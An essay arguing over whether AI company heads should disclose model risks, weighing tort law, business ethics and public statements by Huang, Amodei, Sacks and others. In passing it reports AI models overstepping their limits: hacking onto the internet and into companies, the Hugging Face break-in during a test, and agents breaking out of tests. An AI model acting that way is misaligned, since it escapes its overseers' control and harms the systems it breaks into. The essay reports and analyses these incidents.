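A manufacturer that knows of a hidden danger in its product has to warn the people who use it. The same reasoning suggests that AI companies have to warn people of any hidden dangers they know of in their models. The manufacturer's duty is well established in American tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. It is set out in section 388 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a 1965 summary of court decisions that judges often follow. A supplier can be liable if it knows that a product is likely to be dangerous, has no reason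 to believe that users will realise this, and does not take reasonable care to inform them.

The duty to disclose risks depends on company heads knowing things the public doesn't. Hinton, Bengio and many others have been saying for years that advanced AI might be catastrophic, so a chief executive who repeats this tells the public little except that he agrees. But only his company knows when a test of an unreleased model has gone badly. The argument for disclosure is therefore strongest for a company's own findings and incidents, and much weaker for forecasts.

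It also matters whether anyone can use the warning. The later Restatement on product liability, from 1998, covers dangers that a seller discovers after the sale. Under Section 10, the duty to warn depends on whether the seller can identify the people at risk, whether they can act on a warning and whether the danger justifies the burden of giving one. A notice that a new model can break into a certain kind of hospital software would probably meet these conditions, whereas a speech about the end of civilisation would give the hospital nothing to act on.

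California's supreme court drew a similar line in two cases about threats of murder. In *Tarasoff* (1976), it held that therapists whose patient threatens a particular person may have to warn that person. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had told officials he would kill some child in his neighbourhood. The county released him, and he killed a child there. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighbourhood, partly because a general warning would have done little good.

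An AI catastrophe threatens everybody, so it looks more like *Thompson*. But an AI company knows of particular people who could act, such as officials who can order tests and engineers who can repair software. Its duty to warn is clearest toward them.

Engineers' codes of ethics require them to protect the public, even when no particular victim can be identified. The first rule of America's National Society of Professional Engineers is to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If someone overrules an engineer in a way that endangers life, the engineer must notify the employer and any other appropriate authority. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computing professionals, tells members to report signs of danger in a system and says they may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. These codes bind only members, and a chief executive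 doesn't have to be one. They also allow members to tell a regulator rather than the public, which matters when the information is itself dangerous.

### When the facts could help an attacker

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were using unreleased models to look for flaws in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps payments and private messages secure. Both companies then had to decide how much to tell the public about what they had found.

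In November Anthropic privately showed some results to outside cryptographers. Rumours of a devastating breakthrough spread for days, as Knodel (2026) recounts in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*. On 30 November Anthropic published the papers. More than 20 cryptographers who had come together that weekend judged that the new attack fell far short of breaking current standards.

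Elliot Glazer wrote that Anthropic and everyone else who had kept the secret for weeks had "caused unnecessary panic". Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Glazer's post in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thought it unfair to blame Anthropic for other people's coverage. Knodel wished commentators had waited for the papers.

Alarm can do harm, because people may rush to change systems that were safe or ignore the next warning if the last one proved unfounded. In this case, though, the alarm spread while the public had rumours but no official account. Anthropic eventually gave people the results with an independent judgement of how much they mattered, and a longer silence probably would not have calmed anyone. The few weeks of private review were still useful because they gave the cryptographers more time to form that judgement.

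The companies were also holding back something more serious. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They saw no immediate threat to the public, but urged everyone to speed up the move to newer standards, and said they would finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

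Defenders learned from this that a weakness exists and what to do about it. Attackers also learned that it exists, but not how to exploit it. The public has to trust the companies' claims that they reported the weaknesses "promptly" and that there is no immediate threat, because outsiders can't check the first without the dates or the second without the methods. Independent experts with access to the secret material could check both.

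The National Security Agency asked the two companies to suspend this research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies' statement announced no suspension and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. That argument supports looking for weaknesses but doesn't settle how much to publish. The danger of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold methods and tell defenders first, but not to conceal a problem's existence from people who need to fix it.

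### What an audience infers from praise alone

Leaders who praise a technology in public invite listeners to form an opinion of it. If they omit dangers that would change that opinion, they mislead their listeners, even if everything they say is true. On this argument, leaders who promote AI must also disclose its risks.

The law of fraud recognises the same wrong. Under section 529 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a true statement is a fraudulent misrepresentation if the speaker knows that what it omits makes it materially misleading. A person suing for fraud must also show, among other things, that they relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result, so few members of the public could sue successfully over an optimistic speech.

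All advertising leaves things out. This usually fools no one, but it misleads people who have no way of knowing what is missing. A car advertisement needn't mention crashes because buyers already know about them. When OpenAI celebrated an unreleased model's mathematical work in May 2026, readers could not have known that the same model had hacked its way onto the internet.

This argument does not apply to a leader who keeps quiet about both the benefits and the dangers. It also does not show that Huang or Zuckerberg is misleading anyone when he plays down the risk of catastrophe, if he believes what he says. But it would still require Zuckerberg to disclose a test result at Meta that suggested the risk was greater than he had claimed.

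### Facts that voters need

On *60 Minutes*, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman to make decisions about AI. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). He said he was deeply uncomfortable that a few companies and a few people were making these decisions, and that this was one reason he had always favoured regulation.

His discomfort points to an argument about democracy. Citizens should have a say in decisions that could change or end their lives. They can't have a meaningful say without the relevant facts, and AI companies hold many of those facts, so the companies' leaders should disclose them. James Madison wrote in 1822 that popular government without popular information is the prologue to "a Farce or a Tragedy; or, perhaps both". Immanuel Kant had proposed a stricter test in 1795, under which an action that affects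 other people's rights is wrong if making its guiding principle public would defeat it. A company that could build its next model only by hiding what it thought of the danger would fail Kant's test.

Voters elect governments to make some decisions for them, and governments keep military secrets that few voters ever learn. Private briefings for officials may likewise be enough for the details of a cyberattack. But if AI leaders brief only officials on the larger question of whether to build such systems at all, voters can't judge what their officials did with the information. The officials may not be ready to decide that question either. Axios described most members of Congress as "woefully uninformed" about AI and its effects on their constituents.

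Voters need to know how large the leaders think the danger is, why some of their own researchers disagree, and who can stop a project, but they don't need the technical methods. They also need to know the possible benefits. Amodei told Axios that one very possible future was a world in which "cancer is cured", the economy grows by 10 per cent a year and a fifth of people have no job. A manufacturer's duty to warn would cover only the unemployment, but a citizen deciding how to vote has to weigh the benefits as well.

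### If it is so dangerous, why not stop?

A leader could meet all of these demands and still be building the thing he warns about. Under the 1998 Restatement on product liability, a company can't just warn about a danger that it could reasonably have designed out of its product. Amodei's comparison to cigarette companies also implies that warnings aren't enough, since he faulted the companies for failing to prevent the harm as well as for their silence.

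In a Reuters report published in The Standard, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, said, "If you're doing a very dangerous thing, you should just slow down." He said the companies overstate how much they need to coordinate and "could just stop unilaterally."

The usual reply is that others would build the technology anyway. "You can't just step in front of the train and stop it," Amodei told Axios, though he thought people could still steer it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) reports that Musk has given a similar reason for taking part in the race. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Reuters that senior people at the companies have "convinced themselves" both that they "are the good guys" and that stopping alone would make things worse.

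Some of the best support for the reply comes from people who want a halt. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. But they estimate that if the whole United States paused on its own, it might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A single American company would presumably gain less, because its American rivals would carry on. Scher and colleagues conclude that a halt has to be international.

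The reply assumes that rivals are determined, but also that the company is safer than whoever would replace it, and that its presence doesn't speed up the race by attracting money, training researchers and showing competitors what works. To use invented figures, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent with the company in the race. If the chance would rise to 12 per cent without it, leaving would make the world more dangerous. If it would fall to 8 per cent, the company is adding to the danger, however frankly its chief executive talks about it.

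"Then stop" also rests on assumptions. In one version, quitting would have to lower the overall risk, or at least persuade others to follow. Another version rests on the view that some work is wrong to do even if a worse person would do it instead. The philosopher Bernard Williams illustrated this view in 1973 with the story of George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job helping to develop them. If George refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job. Someone who counts only consequences will tell him to accept. Williams thought this misses something important, because George would be the one making the weapons.

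A company also has options between carrying on and quitting for good, such as delaying one training run or publicly committing to stop if a particular test goes badly. It can take these steps on its own, and a short delay sets it back much less than leaving the field would.

A leader who relies on the reply is making a claim about his own company, and an estimate of the overall danger, such as 10 per cent, doesn't support it. To judge whether he should keep building, the public would need to know how he thinks the danger would change if his company stopped, and why.

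## Why might they be right to promote the industry?

Jensen Huang said in May 2026 that his greatest worry about AI was that Americans would be too frightened to use it. Speaking at a conference of the Milken Institute, an economic think tank, he added that it was the industry's job "not to scare everybody". He also said that companies still had a lot of safety technology to invent, and he wanted them to get on with that work and tell people they were serious about it (Milken Institute, *Leading in the Age of AI*, 2026). If he is right, a chief executive who promotes AI may be serving the public as well as the company.

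### Who makes the case, and what they stand to gain

Huang has argued this way for well over a year. In Paris in June 2025, he said he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*). A year later he told the Associated Press, "I would advocate that everybody use AI." *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump* (Boak, 2026) reports that he compared AI to cars, saying that people once saw cars as killers of children, but society adapted by building pavements and crossings and keeping children from playing in the road. He also accepted that AI needs some regulation and safety standards.

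In July, Jensen Huang called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense". He said that scaring workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger, as Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* reports. He was more careful on 14 September, the day Trump telephoned him on stage. *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Huang praised Jacob Coxon's "great courage" in speaking out about Anthropic, but dismissed predictions of the end of the world as "not grounded in science".

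Huang's commercial interest goes beyond selling chips, because Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4 per cent on the day of the call (The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*), as investors worried that a slowdown would cut spending on AI. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, thinks Huang is "talking his own book" but is also "genuinely a techno-optimist" (Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026).

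Huang also has a political interest. Nvidia won approval to resume some chip exports to China while he was building a friendship with Trump. On 12 November 2026 he resigned after reports about his private life, and five days later the board refused to take him back. It reinstated him on 23 November after Trump intervened. WPXI's *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid* quotes Trump as saying, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." Huang made all the remarks above before his reinstatement, so it can't explain them, but he now owes Trump a large favour.

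Trump's own interest is partly electoral. He called the danger a hoax seven weeks before the midterm elections, and he promotes data centres as a source of wealth. In December 2025 he also announced that the government would take 25 per cent of Nvidia's sales of one advanced chip to China. Even so, he told Huang on the call that "we have to be a little bit careful" (Raj, 2026, *I'm telling you, it's a hoax*). His administration had gone further in June, when it placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models and the company shut off public access to them.

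David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI and cryptocurrency adviser until the spring of 2026, still co-chairs the president's council on science and technology. He told CBS News that companies must make their products safe, or "step aside for people who can do that", but that they shouldn't make the public afraid that they are doing a bad job. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* lists Facebook and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, among the companies he has invested in.

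### The price of delay

Amodei has given one of the best examples of the harm slow progress does. His father died in 2006 of an illness that doctors could then cure about half the time. Three or four years later they could cure roughly 95 per cent of cases, according to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*. Had the better treatment come four years sooner, it would have saved about 45 more of every 100 patients in that time. If AI speeds up medical research, slowing AI down will likewise lead to deaths, and nobody will be able to identify the people who died because of the delay.

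Delay also costs income. If AI adds one percentage point to the annual growth of the American economy, which produces about $30 trillion a year, getting it a year late leaves the country about $300 billion a year poorer from then on.

The harms of delay have to be weighed against any safety it brings. Cancer kills nearly 10 million people a year. If AI will eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a slowdown postpones this by six months, about 500,000 more people will die. A catastrophe that killed everyone would end about 8 billion lives, so the slowdown would save more lives than it loses if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by more than about 0.006 percentage points.

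For someone who puts the danger at 10 per cent, the delay would be justified if it removed only one part in 1,600 of that danger. But someone who thinks there is no danger, or that six more months would do nothing to reduce it, will regard all 500,000 deaths as a waste. The size of the benefits, which advocates talk about most, hardly affects the answer unless the risk is tiny or the delay useless.

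The calculation is also about slowing down, not about speaking candidly. A warning leads to deaths only if it delays something useful. For example, a chief executive who tells hospitals that a new model can break into their software does not delay cancer research.

### The price of alarm

Still, frightened people sometimes turn down things that would have helped them. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Germany closed eight nuclear reactors almost at once and the last three in 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that air pollution from the fossil fuels burned to replace nuclear power was killing about 1,100 people a year, far more than radiation from the accident killed.

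Huang fears something similar in the job market. In *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*, Ma (2026) reports his example of graduates who hear that AI will take programmers' jobs and choose another career, leaving the country short of engineers. He blamed chief executives who "adopt a God complex" and think they know everything, and pointed out that demand for software engineers was rising. A student who gave up programming because Amodei forecast that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear might already regret it. The forecast could still come true, though, because Amodei allowed up to five years from May 2025.

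Huang's boldest claim is that alarm makes AI less safe. On the podcast No Priors in January 2026, he said that constant pessimism was scaring people away from "the investments in AI that makes it safer". Gizmodo objected that he had not explained how the extra money would do this. He gave more of an explanation at the Milken Institute, where he said that engineers cannot think of every way a product might fail, so they have to put it on the market and fix what goes wrong. Planes and cars became safe through use, and on this view AI's faults will go undiscovered if the public is too scared to use it.

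This is a fair description of how engineers deal with frequent, small failures, such as a chatbot that gives bad advice. It doesn't apply to a failure too large for anyone to fix afterwards. Public use also wouldn't have revealed the fault behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the break-in happened during a test.

Investors haven't reacted as Huang feared, either. Two months after Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It then used a six-week delay in training to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment. Huang told the journalist Ezra Klein in September that most AI companies put 80 per cent of their effort into making models more capable. He expected that balance to flip, and said the computing power used for evaluation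 could grow tenfold (Dina (2026), in *Don't ship the product*). So spending on safety seems to be rising along with the alarm, though one company's success with investors doesn't prove that fear does no harm elsewhere.

### If China gets there first

Trump sums up the China argument as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Sacks says that if American companies pause, Chinese ones "will race ahead". Amodei accepts much of this. In his November essay, he wrote that one reason not to stop is the need to keep authoritarian states from building AI first.

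Huang means something different by losing. He told the Milken Institute that every country should have AI, so another country getting it would not be the worst outcome. He said America gained the most from the last industrial revolution because it applied the technology, and that it could fall behind this time if Americans are too afraid to do the same. He wants American buyers to get the best chips first, but also wants Nvidia to sell abroad, including to China. Amodei backs three bills that would tighten export restrictions on advanced technology such as Nvidia's chips, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. Each man's policy suits his own company, because Nvidia would like Chinese customers and Anthropic would like weaker Chinese competitors.

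Whether the China argument works depends on the danger in question. It matters a great deal who builds AI first if the fear is that a government will use it to dominate others. But if the fear is that nobody will be able to control AI, an American system could be just as deadly as a Chinese one, and hurrying to build it would bring the disaster sooner.

Even where the argument is strong, it mainly supports moving quickly and withholding technical details that would help a Chinese company catch up. It supports silence about the danger itself only if voters who knew the danger would demand a halt, and would be wrong to do so. A chief executive who keeps quiet for that reason takes the decision away from voters. He also fails Kant's test, because his plan would stop working if he announced it.

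### What the company can ask of its chief executive

A chief executive works for the company's owners, and disclosing risks could frighten customers away. The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known argument for putting the owners first in the New York Times Magazine in September 1970. He wrote that an executive is an employee of the shareholders and should run the business as they wish, which usually means making as much money as possible within the law and the ethical customs of society. He argued that an executive who gives up profit for a public cause is in effect taxing the shareholders and deciding how to spend the tax, without having been elected to do either.

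Amodei also says that nobody elected him, and takes this as a reason for regulation. Friedman would have agreed that governments should set the rules, but would have told the chief executive to concentrate on his business until they did. Friedman's doctrine is less clear about a company whose owners want more than money, or about a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic, whose directors must also weigh a public purpose.

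Friedman attached a condition that people often forget. Companies should pursue profit only in open and free competition, "without deception or fraud". How much this rules out is easiest to see with the imaginary company whose testers find, a month before launch, that its model can break into well-defended systems. The chief executive could go through three stages:

1. Emphasis. He praises the model as a security tool.
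2. Silence. He says nothing about the test.
3. Denial. When a reporter asks, he says that the model can't do such things.

Friedman's doctrine plainly allows executives to promote their industry and forbids them to lie about its risks. It also allows them to stay silent about those risks unless their silence amounts to deception, but Friedman didn't say when it does.

The philosopher Arthur Applbaum was more suspicious of people who appeal to their job. In *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999) he discussed Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served the king, then beheaded him and later the king's enemies. Sanson could say at every stage that he was only doing his duty. Applbaum argued that a role can't normally make a wrong act right. In his view, a lawyer who tries to make a jury believe something he knows to be false is deceiving the jury, even if his colleagues call it zealous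 advocacy. He thought an exception requires an institution that even the people it harms could reasonably accept.

Two companies in a lawsuit might accept that each side's lawyer will be partial, because each has one. But the hospital with old software has nobody to speak for it when the AI company decides what to announce. On Applbaum's reasoning, the chief executive may praise his model, since everyone expects that, but he can justify silence about the test only if somebody else can find out about it and warn the hospital.

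The philosopher Joseph Heath starts from the reason societies let companies seek profit. In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), he argues that competition usually turns the pursuit of profit into lower prices and better products. This happens only under certain conditions, such as buyers knowing what they are getting and companies bearing the costs they cause. When these conditions don't hold, economists call it a market failure. Heath thinks it is wrong for a company to make money from a market failure, even if the law allows it.

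A hidden danger to bystanders involves two market failures, because buyers don't know about it and it harms people other than the buyers. Heath would therefore object to the company's silence about the test if it helped sell the model. He also thinks that companies shouldn't oppose rules meant to correct market failures, or put up barriers that keep competitors out. Companies that warn about risks would be putting up such barriers if they used safety rules to protect their market position.

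| What the chief executive does | Friedman | Applbaum | Heath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasises the model's value for security | Allowed | Allowed, because listeners expect it | Allowed, if accurate |
| Stays silent about the test | Allowed, unless it deceives people | Allowed only if others can learn of it and speak for those at risk | Forbidden, if the company profits from the ignorance of buyers or bystanders |
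| Denies what the test found | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Denial here means contradicting something the speaker knows, and nothing suggests that Huang does this when he dismisses the end of humanity.

### Leaving the warnings to others

The advocates' most attractive argument is that chief executives don't have to do every job themselves. Companies promote their products, regulators inspect them, scientists look for faults, and journalists report what companies would rather not discuss. Society may learn more by dividing the work this way, as courts do between opposing lawyers, than by waiting for companies to criticise themselves.

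But courts give each side the power to obtain evidence from the other. Sometimes only one side appears before a judge, for example to ask for an emergency order. The American Bar Association's model rules then require the lawyer to reveal all the material facts, including those that hurt the client, because no opponent is there to present the other side's case.

The events of 2026 show how often only an AI company can report what its models did. Hugging Face noticed that someone had broken in, a week before OpenAI said that its models were responsible. Google's Gemini hacked into three companies in May, but the public didn't learn of it until September, when Google disclosed it after the Wall Street Journal asked. Outsiders helped expose both incidents. Anthropic's three break-ins are harder to reconcile with the argument for relying on outsiders, because Anthropic found them by reviewing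 141,000 test runs, which no regulator or journalist could have done without the company's records.

Some of the advocates' own remarks weaken the argument. Huang told the Milken Institute that the industry must make AI safe "because only we know how to do that", which would mean regulators can't do it for them. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) quotes a post in which Sacks acknowledged, "I don't see what you see in the lab." Sacks had been the president's chief adviser on AI, so most other critics will see even less. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News) reports that several of the top AI companies have committed, in an agreement with Trump, to police their own models, which makes the industry's advocates responsible for inspecting it too.

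Company employees can supply some of what is missing. More than 1,300 of them said in a letter that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone. Huang disagreed when Klein put this to him, arguing that nobody forces a company to sell an untested product. "Don't ship the product," he said, adding that if companies can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". He has also said that "whistleblowing is fine", but a society that relies on whistleblowers learns about problems only when somebody is willing to risk a career.

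Huang supports a better remedy, outside safety auditors. In Paris he had already said of AI development, "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe." If auditors could see what employees see and publish what they found, a chief executive could promote the company with a clearer conscience, because someone else could warn the public. If the auditors reported only to the company, the chief executive would still be the only one able to do so.

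### When the warning is what misleads

Advocates reply that exaggerated warnings deceive people too. Huang's favourite example is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 statement that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still need radiologists. Huang told Klein that Hinton's estimate of the chance of societal destruction had no basis in science either.

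Yann LeCun has given the best scientific support for this reply. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025. In October 2023 he told the Financial Times that debate about existential risk was premature until somebody had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. He argues that language models, which learn from text, have little grasp of the physical world and little ability to plan. He has compared worrying about superhuman AI to worrying in 1925 about the safety of jet airliners. Engineers made jets reliable by improving their engines over decades, which they couldn't have done before the engines existed.

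LeCun worked for a company that opposed strict rules on AI when he said this. He has since founded his own, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to build an alternative to language models, so he now benefits if people think language models are a dead end. His argument is also weaker now, because language models have solved the Navier–Stokes problem and broken into other companies' computers, even though they still don't learn like cats. A system can evidently be dangerous without the kind of learning LeCun had in mind.

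The general point about exaggeration still holds, because the rule that a half-truth can be a fraud applies to frightening half-truths as well as comforting ones. A leader who describes the worst case but omits his reasons for doubting it has misled his listeners, and people who change careers or oppose a hospital's new software as a result may be worse off. To correct the error, he would have to tell them about his doubts rather than praise the industry.

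Huang wants chief executives to "ground ourselves to talking about the facts". A leader who took that advice literally would stop estimating the odds that AI will end the world, or claiming that they are zero. The leader would also have to publish test results and incidents, including any that journalists had not yet asked about.

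## Are the warnings themselves a way of selling?

Huang and Sacks complain that AI leaders exaggerate the danger. Other critics add that exaggerating it is good for business. Michael Burry, the investor who foresaw the 2008 US housing collapse, called the warnings of September 2026 self-serving "hype and puffery", according to Goble's *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety* (2026). That same month, the Associated Press asked analysts and former insiders what the companies stood to gain, in an analysis the Los Angeles Times ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*.

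Critics make four different claims, often in the same breath. Each predicts something that outsiders can check.

| Claim | How a warning would pay | What we should then see |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Customers assume that a dangerous model must be a powerful one | Companies with AI to sell talk up the danger, especially in skills that customers want |
| Market protection | Alarmed governments write rules that only large companies can afford | Leaders ask for rules that burden smaller rivals more than themselves |
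| Distraction | Talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI does now | People who hear about extinction worry less about bias, job losses or misinformation |
| Investors | Caution makes the company look like a safe place for money | Warnings come just before share sales, and investors reward them |

A leader can believe a warning and still profit from it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf criticises Amodei even though he thinks Amodei's concern is genuine. He says he can't credit Altman or Musk with the same sincerity.

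### Did the companies invent the danger?

In October, the blogger Scott Alexander replied to the critics in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He called their stories "clearly false" for three reasons: experts outside the companies are just as worried, the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

Alexander supports the first reason with a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. They questioned 1,580 researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Alexander also points to people who left AI companies and kept warning, at some personal sacrifice. Daniel Kokotajlo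 risked about $2 million in shares when he quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it.

Agreement this broad makes it very hard to believe that the companies made the danger up, but it doesn't show that catastrophe is every expert's main worry. When Saeri and colleagues asked their specialists which three kinds of AI risk concerned them most for 2025 to 2030, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8 per cent. Concentration of power got 23.5 per cent, and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality each got 21.6 per cent.

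Outside experts also hear the companies' warnings, so their opinions aren't completely independent. At an evening event at Harvard with a talk and a two-sided conversation, the audience's median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). But people who already knew the subject changed their estimates less, which suggests that researchers are harder to sway. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the experts who knew least about AI safety tended to be the least concerned.

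Alexander's second reason is strongest for Amodei, who was discussing the risk in 2013, before he worked in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped they could cooperate. That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed to OpenAI's executives that AI labs form a coalition and eventually work with an international body. The plan Amodei published in September 2026 looks a lot like that one, so he can't have thought it up for Anthropic's share sale.

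The early record is less favorable to Altman. His 2015 warning came shortly before OpenAI launched, and fear of dangerous AI was one of the reasons given for founding it.

A belief someone has held for a decade also cannot explain why he voices it more loudly in some months than in others. Altman's tone softened in 2025 and hardened again in 2026. Events explain some of the change, since the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation both came shortly before Amodei's September essay. But the essay also came close to the midterm elections and Anthropic's share sale. Alberto called Amodei's timing "impeccable", partly because others had prepared the public for his message, but still thought he was mostly honest.

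Whether a plot would be foolish depends on what the warnings earn and what they cost.

### Danger as an advertisement

If talk of extinction sold AI, everyone selling AI would presumably use it. Zuckerberg, Nadella and Huang all sell AI or AI chips, but they either dismiss the danger or say little about it. Leaders who want to impress customers can describe what a model does well without mentioning extinction.

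Warnings about losing control of AI seem especially poor advertisements. A company that wants an agent to handle its accounts needs it to follow instructions, and won't be reassured to hear that similar agents broke out of a test. Many businesses aren't looking for superintelligence anyway. In *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, Olson (2026) points out that many would rather have smaller, cheaper models for particular tasks, and that OpenAI cut the price of its small Luna model by 80 per cent in July as customers watched their spending.

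The claim that warnings are a way of selling is more plausible when the warning is about a particular skill that customers would pay for, such as Astra's ability to find security flaws. OpenAI's warning about Astra would have been good marketing even if nobody at the company had intended that.

Critics often trace the use of warnings as marketing to 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote text, because it could be misused. Tech Trenches, a software engineer's blog, calls later warnings the "same song". Withholding the model brought it attention. But OpenAI released the full version that November and had no commercial product until 2020. It did need capital, and a month after announcing GPT-2 it set up a company that could take investors' money. So the episode fits an effort to attract investors better than one to attract customers.

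Sales figures don't show whether the warnings help sell the product. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third, according to the German investment article *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026). The warnings evidently didn't scare customers off, but customers would have bought more even without them if the models got better. Revenue also grew fastest before Amodei's September essay.

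### Rules that smaller rivals can't afford

In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when rules are shaped to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which is sympathetic to Sacks, also quotes him conceding that loss of control and widespread job losses are "legitimate things to worry about". He objected that he saw no evidence to justify the scale of the alarm. In August 2026 he compared testing models before release to queuing at the DMV, the American driving-licence office.

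The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* extends the charge to pacing, arguing that its burden would strangle new companies but not large ones. Suppose that tests, auditors and paperwork cost each company $50 million a year. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much in about six and a half hours. A start-up that has raised $500 million would spend a tenth of that on compliance every year.

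Amodei's plan would exempt most start-ups, because it covers only companies at or near the frontier. The exemption helps a small company that builds an app on someone else's model, but not one trying to catch up with Anthropic, which is the kind of rival an established company would most like to stop.

A waiting period would affect competition differently from a fixed cost. Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to build its successor. If the rule applied only to the leaders, companies just behind them could use those months to catch up. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June. If the rule slowed everyone equally, however, it would tend to preserve the current order, and Karpf notes that Anthropic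 is winning. Whether the rule protected Anthropic would therefore depend on which companies regulators applied it to.

Companies can also protect their market by controlling how they are inspected. Conrad Stosz used to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal agency that tests models companies submit voluntarily. He told the Associated Press that the companies were promising to set their own terms for audits and choose their own evaluators, rather than asking for more oversight from that agency. Stosz now works for Transluce, an evaluation lab that has tested the companies' systems, so he has a professional stake in how they arrange audits.

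Karpf doubts that evaluators would stay independent without the force of law. He argues that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's engineers and earns a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. This criticism applies to the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September. It applies less well to Amodei's November proposal, because that would have the government or licensed outsiders test models and block unsafe ones.

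Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, described a barrier to competition that doesn't depend on new laws. If investors and chip suppliers see the largest AI companies as the safest bet, those companies can get money and computing power that smaller rivals can't. "They're creating a wall or a moat," he told the Associated Press.

The proposals therefore contain much of what the market-protection claim predicts, but we can't tell from them why the leaders made them. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how American laws against Sunday alcohol sales suited both Baptists, who disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally when the shops were shut. A chief executive who fears AI and leads the market can have both kinds of motive. A dangerous model may need expensive tests even if they also keep rivals out, so the question is whether a cheaper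 rule would make people equally safe.

### Does extinction crowd out everything else?

Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that "once again we're talking about existential risk" while neglecting present dangers. She gave the example of military AI, which already helps to kill people. The analysis also lists surveillance, the environmental effects of data centres and "uncontrolled hacking incidents" among the subjects the companies would rather avoid. Hacking fits poorly on that list, because Amodei and Altman both cited the Hugging Face break-in as evidence for their warnings.

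Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such talk makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total:

- Study 1, in February, had 3,000 Americans.
- Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.
- Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

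The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, so they couldn't choose them afterwards to suit the results. Three groups each read five news headlines with short opening texts about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

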